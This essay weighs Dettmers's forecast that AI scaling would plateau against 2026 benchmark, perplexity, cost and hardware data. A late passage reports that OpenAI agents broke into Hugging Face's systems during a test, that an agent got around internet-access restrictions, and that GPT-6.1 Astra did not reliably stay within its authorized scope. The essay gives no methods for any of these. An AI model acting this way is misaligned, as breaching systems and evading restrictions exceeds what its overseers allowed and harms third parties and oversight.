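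Training runs grew much faster than chips improved. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and Grok 4 about 1,600 times as much. Dettmers had allowed for a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from better hardware and better-suited networks combined. He was writing about capability rather than FLOP, so the comparison is loose, but a run of more than about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-3's total, would exceed the top of his range.

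### A plateau that didn't come

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* was published in December 2025, three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. In it, Dettmers defended an earlier remark that Gemini might signal a plateau, after which there might be no more meaningful improvements. He said he expected more scaling to help, but he called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a convenient way to check, because it combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$. The expected score is then

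$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect the tests. The size of a point is arbitrary, so 20 more points doesn't mean 20 percent more intelligence.

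| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 to 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

GPT-6 Astra's score is shown as a range because it differs between editions of the index. It is 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) and 169 in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the two, but that moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

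The record rose 28 points in the 32 months before Gemini 3 Pro and 20 points in the 12 months after it. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the record rose faster than that trend in the year after Dettmers's remark. Gemini 3 Pro's score is uncertain, but the rise would still be almost 16 points if the score were at the top of its 90 percent interval, about 158. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point above the trend.

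A second test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a program into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own method for managing the model's working context. The 37-point gain came from software around the model and required no larger training run.

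### OpenAI's prediction errors

Test scores can rise because developers train for the tests. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure closer to what scaling is supposed to improve, the error its *base models* make when they predict text. A base model is one that has been through pre-training only. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

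where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent (this is a geometric average). GPT-4 scored 0.91, which corresponds to 40 percent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that its models have since gone below 0.8. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to answer mathematical questions that had been open for a long time.

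Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so the ratio is rough, but the acceleration is clear. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation of his title.

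Dettmers was roughly right about pre-training at OpenAI up to the end of 2025. When he called recent scaling unimpressive, OpenAI's base models had been improving slowly for about three years. Most of the progress in that period came from *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best models without this ability gained only 6 points a year on the ECI. The trend at OpenAI changed about two months after Dettmers published.

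The new pace can't last indefinitely either. No model can predict text perfectly, because a writer can always continue in more than one way. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't know the lowest value any model could achieve. Falling by 0.156 a year, a model at 0.76 would reach 0.60 in about a year, which may or may not be possible. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the figures could exaggerate progress on other kinds of text.

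Some analysts had expected progress in reasoning models to slow too. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI, reports that more than two-thirds of the models' improvement came from running them for longer on each question. Repeating that increase would take far more chips than manufacturers can add in a year. The hardware argument is good, but developers also found a way to get better results from shorter outputs. On one of OpenAI's internal tests of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra with 22 percent fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

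### The forecasts that come due in 2027

Dettmers gave scaling "one, maybe two more years", so his forecast runs until December 2027. Benchmark scores can't show whether he is right, because they also rise when developers find better methods. The size of the largest training runs could show this, but the leading developers haven't published it for their closed models of 2026. Outsiders have only rough estimates, so they can't say how much of the year's progress came from larger runs.

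The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI, in a footnote, attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, without separating the two, and only partly to AI systems doing research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently.

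Either explanation is a problem for Dettmers. If larger runs produced the gains, scaling was still working a year after he called its results unimpressive. If better methods produced them, progress depends less on hardware than he thinks, and his view that research on network designs now brings only small refinements looks too pessimistic. Scaling could still end when he predicted, but it would then matter less.

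Dettmers's claim about racks is harder to judge because larger racks are still on the way. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra NVL576 will be available in sufficient numbers only in 2029, or perhaps late 2028. Dettmers's date was too early if such a system gets much more work out of each chip than today's racks do, but he was right if it costs more and gains little. FLOP/s would be the wrong unit for this comparison, since Bogaart and colleagues report that inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed.

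The forum post also shows how difficult it is to predict a model's ability from its developer's racks. It predicted that OpenAI would spend 2026 catching up with Google's and Anthropic's late-2025 models, because it would lack racks that can serve very large models cheaply. The post allowed for better methods, and it may have been right about model size. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 12 points more on the ECI than Gemini 3 Pro and held the record until November.

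### What high scores leave open

The 20-point rise in 2026 would have been very unlikely if progress had stopped at the end of 2025, so it is strong evidence against an early plateau. But the 2026 scores would look the same whether progress stops in 2030, short of general AI, or never stops, so we can't use them to tell whether there will be a later plateau.

High scores also don't mean that a model can do a job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could "not yet" do the staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of the two newer models in its title, which top the ECI, and four others. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

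In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. This is a blogger's impression, though a well-informed one. Dettmers's 2020 definition required a system that never makes "silly" mistakes, so a model can set records in mathematics and still not meet it.

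Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the result stands, claims of a plateau in 2026 will be hard to defend, though it still wouldn't show that a machine can do the full range of human intellectual work.

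No claim to have built general AI has won wide acceptance. The ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is general AI, regardless of its score on ARC-AGI-3. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, disputed the idea. OpenAI's Noam Brown claimed only that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains".

Physical work, which Dettmers includes in his definition, has further to go. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is a real job, but one failure in 25 is a lot for a factory, and Dettmers thinks automation already works in controlled settings like this one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 79 points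 on a test of how well language models plan and act in the real world, but the firm still calls the test a research preview and is adding harder tasks.

### Costs at the frontier

Dettmers's rule that linear progress needs exponential resources is compatible with the record so far. The ECI has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, while the computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, spending on new capacity has to grow by about 85 percent a year to sustain that rate. Dettmers's forecast for scaling depends on when companies can no longer afford this growth in spending, and the rule can't be used to predict that date.

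The cost of a given level of ability fell sharply over the same period. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, and it matched Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's index at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

The last few points at the top of that index are still expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points at its maximum setting, but Mowshowitz notes that one setting lower it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. OpenAI claims that its model beats Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 percent of the cost, but that comparison uses Fable's maximum setting, which is the most expensive way to run it.

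### Shortages and pauses in 2026

*AI in 2026*, a December 2025 forecast by the investor Sequoia Capital, predicted that many data-centre projects would fall behind schedule during 2026. Additions of computing capacity still grew quickly, although Bogaart and colleagues report a slowdown from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Some signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

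Power, memory chips and interconnects each held developers back in a different way. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked enough buildings with power. SK Hynix, a leading maker of stacked memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. When memory is short, manufacturers can't finish as many chips. More power plants and factories would relieve both shortages, given time.

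The interconnect mostly limited which models companies could sell. The forum post on scaling laws argues that developers had enough computing power in 2026 to train models with tens of trillions of parameters, but that most racks were too small to serve such models efficiently. On this account, developers held back from larger models because they would have been too expensive for customers to use. This effect of limited links between chips is close to what Dettmers had in mind, but it only delays larger models until bigger racks arrive.

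OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work for safety reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

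These pauses make the record harder to interpret. They can only have reduced the amount of training in 2026, so the hardware would have allowed at least as much progress as developers made. Major releases continued that autumn, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. But if the largest training runs stop growing in 2027, a chart of their size won't be enough to tell whether developers reached a physical limit or chose to wait.

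That could soon become a bigger problem for anyone testing Dettmers's forecast. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a set perplexity until they can monitor AI systems better. If they did, progress on OpenAI's measure would level off at that number, even if chips and the links between them kept getting faster.
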